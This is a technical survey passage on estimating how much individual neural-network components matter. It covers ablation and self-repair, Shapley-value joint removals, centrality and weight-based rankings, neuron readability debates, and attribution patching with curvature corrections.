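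However, a straight line doesn't rule out backups. In the formula A + max(0, B − A), the later component's contribution also rises in a straight line as A falls from 1 to 0. A counterweight differs from a backup in that it opposes the answer in the intact model. Some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested did oppose it, but others were inert until the team changed the core. The team also tested only one kind of question, and chose units whose output weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. Their results also differ from Rushing and Nanda's on rescaling, which explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

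Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both mechanisms in the same models. They used the IOI task, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, and accounted for the result with an identity:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, and H is the harm that reaches the output. R is the part restored because "copy-suppression" heads, which normally push the right name down, push less. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from R and 0.51 from B. B may include some components that also normally push the right name down, because it covers every component that the team hadn't classed as copy suppression.

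More direct evidence of backups comes from holding selected heads at their normal outputs so that they can't respond to the ablation. In a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, an ablation that removed 0.85 logits of direct contribution did 0.58 logits of harm. With the backup heads held fixed, the harm rose to 0.88. In the 410-million-parameter version, most of the protection came from copy-suppression heads suppressing less. Holding the backup heads fixed changed the harm only from −0.07 to 0.08, but holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised it to 0.73.

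Self-repair was also weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model restored slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored about a quarter, leaving a loss of 0.38 logits. If this holds for other tasks, single removals may be more trustworthy in larger models than the early studies suggested. The evidence comes from template-based sentences, and for most model sizes only one trained model was tested.

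Two narrower studies show that repair also depends on what the removed component computed and on the model's further training. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablated blocks in an image model with random disturbances of equal size. It reports that the compensation depended on what a block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) follows one head in GPT-2 while the model receives further training on IOI sentences. Self-repair for that head grew steadily until an abrupt change late in training, so a removal effect measured before such training may no longer hold afterwards.

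### Removing components together

To detect redundancy directly, researchers have to remove components in combination, and since they can't test every combination, they sample. The usual method is to draw a random order, remove components one by one in that order, and record the change at each step. The Shapley value of component i is the average of

V(S with i) − V(S)

over all orders, where V is the model's performance and S is the set of components still in place after i goes. It is the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions: the values add up to the whole, interchangeable components get equal values, a component that never makes a difference gets zero, and the values for a sum of two measures are the sums of the separate values.

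Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used Shapley values to score the filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter detects one pattern across the whole image. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Because they needed only to identify the top filters, not to value every filter precisely, they used a bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to choose the most useful next trial. They report that it found the top filters orders of magnitude faster than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values.

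A much smaller network shows what single removals can miss. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. They removed every neuron and every connection one at a time, playing many games each time, and then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which covered only a sample of the possible joint removals.

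Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect on the score, but cutting one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". One input excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Cutting only the loop leaves the neuron too active, and the player freezes. Removing the whole neuron removes both the excitation and the inhibition, so play continues as normal. The two effects cancel out, and no other component acts as a backup. The Shapley values ranked neuron 0 first, attributed its importance to the loop, and gave the connection that excites it a negative value.

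Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals gave a biased picture. That is a fair judgement of how well single removals explain the network, but they did correctly show that the network plays just as well without neuron 0. In a follow-up, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues extended the method to contributions that change over time. They argue that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, because later parts of the network transform that activity.

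The largest model in this group of studies is Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose MLP blocks are split into sub-networks called experts. It has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, 256 in all, and uses two per layer for each token. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated a Shapley value for every expert on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities, again from 1,000 random orders. The computation took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, even though they had reduced the weights to four bits each to save time.

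The intact model got about 65% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts ranked lowest for arithmetic, more than a quarter of the total, lowered its score by 14 points. Removing only the top-ranked expert lowered it by about as much, and without the top 40 the model got nothing right. The ranking clearly separates important experts from unimportant ones. But the test only compares high-ranked experts with low-ranked ones, so it doesn't show that removing experts in 1,000 orders found anything that removing each of the 256 alone would have missed.

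Dixit and colleagues also trained small networks, each with 200 neurons in its hidden layer, to read handwritten digits. Training without a penalty on large weights spread the work across many neurons, and such a network still got half of the digits right after losing its top 40 neurons. Training with a penalty concentrated the work in a few neurons, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. A network's redundancy therefore depends partly on its training.

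A sampled Shapley ranking takes about one evaluation per component for each order sampled. For 256 experts and 1,000 orders, that is roughly 256,000 evaluations, each on a whole set of test questions. Ranking the neurons in the largest model that Li and Subramani studied would take about 350 billion runs with 1,000 orders, compared with the 350 million needed to remove each neuron alone. Researchers have used the method on whole language models only after grouping the neurons into much larger parts.

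### Combinations that never occur in use

Dixit and colleagues scored Mixtral's experts by removing them one at a time, in different orders, and averaging how much performance fell when each was removed. This meant running the model with dozens of experts missing, and often more than a hundred. Nobody uses Mixtral in that state, so a critic can object that the average describes a badly damaged model instead of the one people use. On average, half of the other experts are already gone when a given expert is removed. If performance has already fallen to zero by then, removing that expert can't lower it further, so the expert gets no credit from that order, whatever it does in the intact model.

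One reply is that every ablation is unnatural. Rushing and Nanda warn that even a single ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. Neuroscientists face the same problem, and *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* compares it to the use of artificial stimuli in the laboratory, which researchers don't treat as a reason to stop experimenting. The article recommends disturbing several brain regions together to test causal claims more rigorously. These arguments support removing components together, but they don't justify an average that gives nearly empty networks as much weight as nearly complete ones.

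Observing the intact model can't reveal a backup. In the max(A, B) example, normal operation doesn't show that the output would survive the loss of A, or that it depends on the pair. Only a run with both components missing shows this dependence.

Many components can also be damaged at once in practice, because developers often compress models by pruning, which deletes components, or by quantisation, which stores weights less precisely. Gupta and colleagues simulated both. After they reduced the weights of the retrieval heads to four bits, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. A compressed model may rely on a component that looks dispensable in the intact model.

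A developer who plans to prune a particular set of heads can learn more by removing that set and measuring the result than from Shapley values, which average over all sets. Shapley values are more useful when nobody knows which components will fail, or when the goal is to divide credit among components.

Removing components in pairs is a compromise that keeps the model close to intact. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the two separate losses from the joint loss. In the example, A and B give 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which reveals the backup, while A and C give 0.2 − 0 − 0.2 = 0. Mixtral's 256 experts form 32,640 pairs, about an eighth of the evaluations that the Shapley estimate took. But if a third component could also supply the missing 1, removing any two of the three would cause no loss, and testing pairs would miss the backup.

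## Can wiring, size or readability show which components matter?

Some rankings skip removal and use properties that are easier to assess, such as how a component connects to others, how large its weights or activations are, or whether a person can tell what it responds to. None of these properties estimates how the output would change if the component were removed. They might correlate with removal effects, but checking that requires ablations.

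### Ranking by position in the network

Network scientists have several measures of how central a node is in a graph. The simplest is degree, which is the number of a node's connections or, if the connections have weights, the sum of those weights. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness(v) = the sum, over all pairs of other nodes s and t, of (shortest routes from s to t that pass through v) / (all shortest routes from s to t)

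Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. If A_ij is the strength of the connection between nodes i and j, the scores c satisfy

A c = λ c, or c_i = (1/λ) × the sum of A_ij c_j over all nodes j

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A.

PageRank, which Google's search engine made famous, works on links that have a direction. A "random surfer" follows a random outgoing link with probability α, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to any of the N nodes. The probability of moving from node j to node i is

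G_ij = α S_ij + (1 − α)/N

where S_ij is the share of j's outgoing links that lead to i. A node's PageRank is the fraction of time that the surfer spends there in the long run.

The idea of ranking neurons in this way comes partly from biology. *Google matrix analysis of C.elegans neural network* (Kandiah and Shepelyansky, 2013) computed PageRank for a worm whose 279 connected neurons and 2,990 links biologists had already mapped. AVAR and AVAL, two neurons that relay signals between many others, ranked highest. They also ranked highest when Kandiah and Shepelyansky reversed every link, so that a neuron gained rank from its outgoing connections instead of its incoming ones. Over the whole network, however, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Kandiah and Shepelyansky compared the rankings with what biologists knew about the cells but removed no neurons, so they described the wiring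 without testing what the worm needs.

In an artificial network, the researcher first has to decide what to treat as the graph. The plain wiring of a transformer contains little information about individual components, because every block can pass its output directly to every later block. A component's number of outgoing connections therefore depends only on how early it comes. Betweenness is zero for every component, because the shortest route between any two connected components is the direct link. Eigenvector centrality can't rank the components either, because a directed graph without loops has no eigenvalue other than zero. PageRank still works because it includes random jumps, but rank accumulates towards the output, or towards the input if the links are reversed. To distinguish components in the same layer, a researcher has to use the weights or build a different kind of graph, such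 as one that connects neurons with similar weights or activations.

### Signs, cancellation and inactive neurons

Unlike links between web pages, weights in a neural network can be negative. If A has no negative entries, eigenvector centrality can always give every node a score of zero or more, but negative entries remove that guarantee. PageRank needs probabilities, which can't be negative. Researchers can use absolute values or discard the negative connections, but either choice loses the difference between adding to a signal and subtracting from it.

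Suppose a neuron feeds two others with weights of 3 and −3, and both pass their input unchanged to the output. The neuron's total connection strength is 6 in absolute terms, but its two effects on the output cancel out, so removing it changes nothing. A similar cancellation hid the role of the "do nothing" neuron in Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network.

Another problem with PageRank is that it discards the overall size of a neuron's outgoing weights. It divides each weight by their total, so a neuron whose outgoing weights are all 0.001 passes on as much rank as one whose weights are all 100.

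A graph of the weights also contains no information about which neurons are active. Take two neurons that feed the same output:

| | Outgoing weight | Activation on the inputs in use | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

Neuron A is ten times as central as neuron B by weighted degree. Eigenvector centrality gives the same ratio, because each neuron connects only to the output and its score is proportional to that connection's weight. But A is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, while setting B to zero lowers the output by 2.

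A's high score has some meaning, because A might become active on another input and shift the output by 5 for every unit of activation. The weights show what the neuron could do on any input, while the effect of removing it depends on the inputs tested. Multiplying each weight by the activation that passes through it would put B first, but this requires running the model and is already a step towards estimating an effect on the output.

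### Pruning by eigenvector centrality

Chowdhury, Katlariwala and Kashyap (2025), in *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning*, used centrality to decide which neurons to delete from image classifiers. Their graph is not the wiring. They connect two neurons in the same layer if the neurons have similar incoming weights, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

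A_ij = cos(w_i, w_j) if this is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise

They compute eigenvector centrality on this graph, delete the lowest-scoring neurons, and then fine-tune the smaller network, which means training it further on a new set of pictures. With 30% of neurons deleted from VGG16, a widely used image classifier, the accuracies were:

| | No pruning | Pruning by weight size | Pruning by centrality |
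|---|---|---|---|
| TF-Flowers (5 classes) | 80.4% | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| Oxford-Flowers102 (102 classes) | 30.9% | 28.7% | 43.1% |

On the second set, accuracy was 46.8% with half of the neurons deleted and 45.5% with 90% deleted. With half deleted, raising the similarity threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased accuracy from 43.1% to 48.3%.

The gain on Oxford-Flowers102 is large, and the network's smaller size can't fully explain it, because pruning the same share by weight size brought no gain. But the evidence is thin. Chowdhury and colleagues ran each of these tests only twice, and they report a single run for further tests on the final layer of newer classifiers. They also didn't test deleting neurons at random for comparison.

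Even a solid gain in accuracy would not show that the model depended on the central neurons, because Chowdhury and colleagues measured accuracy only after fine-tuning, when the remaining neurons could have learned to replace the deleted ones. Their results suggest that many high-ranked neurons were unnecessary. Raising deletion from 50% to 90% removed four-fifths of the top-ranked half of neurons, yet accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs at 50%.

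There is also reason to expect this kind of centrality to favour dispensable neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, three with identical incoming weights and one unlike any of them. The three duplicates are all connected to each other with strength 1, and the fourth has no connections. The largest eigenvalue is 2, and the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Pruning by score would therefore remove the fourth neuron first, although it is the only one without a duplicate. Any of the other three could be removed without loss if its outgoing weights were added to those of a duplicate, an adjustment that fine-tuning can make.

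Chowdhury and colleagues describe LLM-Rank, a 2024 method, as applying graph rankings to the attention heads and neurons of large language models and achieving "significant compression with negligible loss". Such a result is evidence that the lowest-ranked components are dispensable as a group, which is what an engineer needs to know before deleting them. It doesn't show that the highest-ranked ones are necessary. To test that, a researcher would have to remove them without further training and compare the damage with that from removing components at random.

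### Large weights and strong activations

Engineers who want a smaller network often delete the weights closest to zero. This takes almost no computation, and a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing. But among large weights, size is a poor guide to necessity. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights in five models, choosing them only because they were large, and saw no measurable effect.

The size of a weight is partly arbitrary. ReLU, a common non-linearity, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 makes its activation 10 times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change exactly. The network still computes the same function, and removing the neuron does the same damage. But the neuron now ranks higher by incoming weights or activation, and lower by outgoing weights. The same rescaling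 works in recent models with a gating matrix, because one of their two sets of incoming weights only multiplies the result.

Multiplying the activation by the length of the outgoing weight vector gives a score that this rescaling can't change. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but not the effect of removing the neuron, since later layers may not use what it adds or may compensate for its absence.

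Ranking by activation alone puts B ahead of A in the earlier example, but it would put a third neuron with an activation of 40 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 ahead of both, even though that neuron contributes only 0.4 to the output. Strong activation also doesn't distinguish a neuron that carries information from one whose activation is always 10. Mean ablation would show that the constant neuron is irrelevant.

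Despite these problems, activation strength has done well in recent tests on language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose MLP blocks consist of many experts. Each time the model ran, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its experts, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) likewise reports that the strongest neuron activations explain most of a model's computation.

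Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations together, so their result can't be explained by each one looking dispensable only because the others backed it up. But they chose which activations to ablate separately for each input, so a neuron they silenced on one text might be among the strongest on the next. Their result therefore ranks activations on a given input and doesn't identify a fixed 92.2% of neurons that a developer could delete. It also doesn't show that each remaining activation is necessary, since many of them could duplicate one another. And a small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to a rare behaviour.

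### Do readable neurons matter more?

Some neurons respond to something a person can name, such as pictures of cats. These neurons do not necessarily matter more to the model than the confusing ones, which may not be noise.

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, describe an early test of this assumption at DeepMind. The team deleted neurons from image classifiers, measured how much performance fell, and compared the drop with each neuron's selectivity, or how far its activity was confined to a single class of picture. They found little relationship between the two, and concluded that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons that responded to a seemingly random mixture of burgers, giraffes and houses. When they deleted progressively larger groups of neurons, networks that could classify new pictures withstood this better than networks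 that had only memorised their training pictures.

The result is still a warning, but overall accuracy can understate the importance of a selective neuron, even one that a class depends on entirely. If a neuron is at zero for everything except cats, setting it to zero can only affect pictures of cats. If one picture in a hundred shows a cat, deleting the neuron can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the network can no longer recognise any cats. Deleting a confusing neuron, which is active on many classes, can lower it by more.

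How readable a neuron seems also depends on how closely researchers have examined it. Many researchers came to regard most neurons as polysemantic, or responding to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including himself, had misread the evidence. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

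Cammarata made a similar claim about language models. He counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate "poles." In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

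In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. As Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi points out, this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90%, because GPT-2 XL is a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. His tools and standards have also changed since 2023, so even this increase partly reflects those changes.

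Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but, according to IBTimes UK, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when another neuron is also active.

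The dispute is about what neurons mean, and settling it wouldn't change which neurons a model depends on. If Cammarata is right, readability is even less useful for ranking neurons, because a property shared by nine in ten poles can't identify the few that matter most.

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues does connect meaning with removal effects. It reports that neurons have most of their influence on later parts of the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that short descriptions also predict these activations best. This doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because Morcos and Barrett compared readable neurons with confusing ones, while Tigges and colleagues compared strong and weak activations of the same neuron.

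Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a description captures what a neuron contributes. They ablated the neuron, had another model simulate its strong activations from the description alone, and put the simulated values in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The percentage measures the description's quality, not the neuron's importance, because it could be equally high whether removing the neuron barely affects the output or ruins it.

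## How do gradients estimate the effect of removing a component?

The gradient measures how much the output responds when a component changes, which wiring, size and readability all leave out. It is the slope of the measure Y with respect to an activation, or the change in Y per unit of activation for a very small change. Suppose a neuron's gradient is 0.5 and patching would lower its activation from 8 to 4. If Y followed a straight line, patching would change Y by 0.5 × (4 − 8) = −2. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching, makes this straight-line estimate for every component at once.

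### One backward pass for all components

Let a be a component's activation on the clean input, and let δ be the change that patching would make to it, so that δ = M_e(x_corr) − M_e(x). If everything else about the input stays fixed, a Taylor expansion gives the measure after patching as

Y(a + δ) = Y(a) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient at a. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. The remainder covers all higher-order terms. For a neuron, these are single numbers and δᵀHδ is just Hδ². For an attention head, a, δ and g are lists of numbers, and g·δ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Subtracting Y(a) from both sides gives the removal effect:

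S(e) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the g·δ term, so it is exact when Y changes linearly with the activation. The same formula applies to zero or mean ablation, with a different δ.

To get δ, a researcher runs the model once on each of the two inputs and saves the activations. To get g, they run one backward pass, the procedure used in training, which works back from the output through the layers and computes the gradient for every activation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts, while attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For the largest model that Li and Subramani studied, 3,000 passes would replace the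 350 million runs needed to fill in the neuron table for one task.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the method to connections between components and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores a connection by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

They also point out that the measure must have a nonzero gradient on the clean run. KL divergence, a common measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, is zero before any patching and can't go lower. The clean run is therefore at a minimum, where all gradients are zero, so attribution patching would give every connection a score of zero. The logit difference avoids this problem.

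### Saturation and cancellation

Suppose the output is tanh(a), an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1, and that ablation moves a from 3 to 0. The true effect is tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995. The slope of tanh at a is 1 − tanh(a)², which is only 0.00987 at a = 3, so the estimate is

g·δ = 0.00987 × (0 − 3) = −0.030

The estimate misses 97% of the effect because the curve is almost flat at 3, and the gradient there doesn't reflect the steep part near zero. Researchers call this problem saturation. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 3, the slope at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 3, about three times the true effect of 0.995. The estimate can therefore be far too low when an experimenter corrupts a component and far too high when they restore it.

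In transformers, saturation often affects attention. A head computes its attention weights from vectors called queries and keys, and the weights for each position add up to 1. If one earlier position already has nearly all the weight, changing a query slightly barely affects the weights, but replacing the query can move the attention to a different position. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement shifted attention substantially.

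Gradients can miss a component's importance when its effects along different paths nearly cancel, even if the estimate for each path is nearly right. A component may affect the output directly and also through later components that counteract it, as happens in erasure. Suppose the direct effect of patching is −10 and the indirect effect is +9, so the true total is −1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, which is 90% too small in magnitude.

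Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP*, which adds a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

To handle cancellation, the method repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the scores' absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that counteracts the component gives −10 instead of −0.1. In a 12-layer model, that one score raises the average to about 1, so the component no longer looks negligible. Two of the neurons this step recovered in Pythia-12B had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The step helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

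Kramár and colleagues use the scores to decide which components to patch first. An overestimate wastes one run, but an underestimated component may never be patched. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets. It missed a small minority of them, and the two fixes recovered some of those.

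To limit the risk from the rest, they patch random groups of low-ranked components and calculate an upper bound on any effect still hidden. The calculation assumes that separate effects roughly add up. Two components that back each other up violate this assumption, and the test could miss them if they are rarely in the same group.

### How close were the early estimates?

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, and the team concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone is weak evidence for this, because random errors in the estimates would also flatten the line. However, the team also took some connections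 whose effects had been badly misestimated and moved them gradually from their clean to their corrupted values. The effect levelled off along the way, as tanh does between 0 and 3.

Despite these errors, EAP recovered published circuits better on two of three tasks than the leading automatic method based on exact patching. Inaccurate scores can still recover a circuit as long as they are larger inside it than outside it.

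### Averaging the gradient along the path

In the tanh example, a single gradient fails because the slope at 3 differs so much from the slope on the rest of the way to 0. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score a model's inputs, uses the average slope along the whole path:

IG(e) = δ · (the average gradient at a + tδ, for t from 0 to 1)

For a single component, this is exactly the removal effect, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change. In practice, researchers average the slopes at a few points. At a = 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the slopes of tanh are 0.027, 0.181 and 0.786, which average 0.331. Multiplying by the change in a, −3, gives −0.994, close to the true −0.995.

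Integrated gradients has the disadvantage that each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang calculate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) that sampling 10 points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a task. Exact patching of all the heads takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. When applied to one component at a time, integrated gradients therefore takes more compute than the exact patching it is meant to replace.

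Researchers can save compute by moving all the components from their clean to their corrupted values together. Each sampled point then takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole model. EAP-IG, which scores connections in this way, is a common method for finding circuits. However, its scores don't estimate the effects of single removals. Suppose that

output = A × B

with both components at 1, and that patching sets a component to 0. Removing A alone changes the output by −1. Attribution patching gets this right, because the slope with respect to A is B, which is 1. On the joint path, B falls to 0 together with A, so the average slope is 0.5 and A's score is −0.5. B's score is also −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, the effect of removing both, so integrated gradients on a joint path divides up a total, much as Shapley values do.

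Integrated gradients, like ablation, depends on the replacement value. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on scoring input tokens, warns that the choice between zeros, padding tokens and average values can change the scores dramatically. The page also says the method usually requires roughly 50 to 300 forward passes.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang estimate the largest term that attribution patching leaves out. The error of attribution patching is

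S(e) − g·δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

They assume that the curvature changes gradually along the path, at a rate of at most L₃. The remainder is then no larger than L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. When ‖δ‖ is small, the curvature term makes up most of the error. Zhang and Wang compare it with the estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

A score close to 0 suggests the estimate is trustworthy, while a score of 1 means the missing term is as large as the estimate. In the tanh example, the second derivative at 3 is −0.0196, so the curvature term is ½ × (−0.0196) × 9 = −0.088. Dividing its size by the estimate, 0.030, gives a reliability score of about 3. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, so this estimate would be flagged.

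Adding the curvature term to the estimate gives −0.030 − 0.088 = −0.118. This is closer to the true effect but still misses 88% of it, because the curvature at 3 also says little about what happens near 0. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the change into K equal steps and computes the gradient g_k and the curvature H_k again at the start of each one:

S(e) ≈ the sum over all K steps of (g_k·δ/K + ½ δᵀH_kδ/K²)

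With three steps, starting at 3, 2 and 1, the contributions are −0.020, −0.139 and −0.740, which add up to −0.898. With five steps, the total is −0.977. In general, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², where K is the number of steps.

A single correction can also make an estimate worse. If a goes from 1 to 3, tanh(a) rises by 0.23. The gradient estimate is 0.84, and adding the curvature term gives −0.44, which has the wrong sign and a larger error.

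The Hessian of a head with 128 numbers has 16,384 entries, but the correction only needs the product Hδ. That product is the gradient of g·δ, so a second backward pass computes it without writing out H. Attribution patching on Pythia-410M took 0.8 seconds per prompt, and the corrected version took 2.2 seconds.

### Does the error come from the neuron or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the non-linearity at the patched component. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were nearly uncorrelated. Using the activation function's curvature as a correction gave errors above 750%.

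However, their local correction leaves out how strongly the output responds to the neuron, which the chain rule multiplies by the neuron's curvature. Their results also suggest that the neuron's non-linearity matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for activations measured before the activation function and 4.3% for activations measured after it. The true effect of patching is the same in both places, so the difference must come from the neuron's non-linearity. Attribution patching of neurons should therefore use the activation after this function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

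The estimates had larger errors for larger components. In the same model, the median error was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream at one layer. A model has few components of that size, so researchers usually have enough compute to patch them exactly.

### Results in five model families

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, completing facts, and "Greater-Than", in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

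| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

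One correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task that the team tested. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where patching changes the activations so much that a single correction overshoots. Five steps reduced the error in every combination where the team tried them. With the same number of backward passes per head, five steps did significantly better than integrated gradients in two of nine comparisons and tied in the other seven.

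The errors on factual prompts remain surprisingly large. Integrated gradients along each head's own path should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows, yet its error with 10 points was 41% for Gemma-2-2B. On IOI in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of 10 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Something other than curvature therefore probably causes some of the gap between estimates and measurements.

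For the factual and Greater-Than tasks, the team corrupted prompts by replacing one token with a random one, which is cruder than using a matched prompt. In a separate test with matched prompts about subjects such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, one correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

The correction improved the rankings much less. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. For GPT-2 on IOI, τ between the estimated and measured rankings of all the heads was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, it rose from 0.719 to 0.734. The correction helped more with the heads near the top, which are the ones used to build a circuit. Attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads for IOI in GPT-2, and the corrected version found all of them. One head that detects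 repeated names should have ranked 7th, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it estimated an effect of 0.174 instead of 0.765. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

### Is it worth correcting a flagged estimate?

Zhang and Wang recommend scoring all components by attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only those. On IOI in GPT-2, they report that correcting only components with a score of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. But the numerator of the reliability score is the correction itself, so anyone who has computed the score can correct any component with a single addition. Flagging therefore doesn't save compute on the basic correction, though it can still show where to use several steps or exact patching.

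The score catches most serious errors but also raises many false alarms. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The share flagged also varies a lot with the test, and was only 7% in another experiment on the same model with the same threshold.

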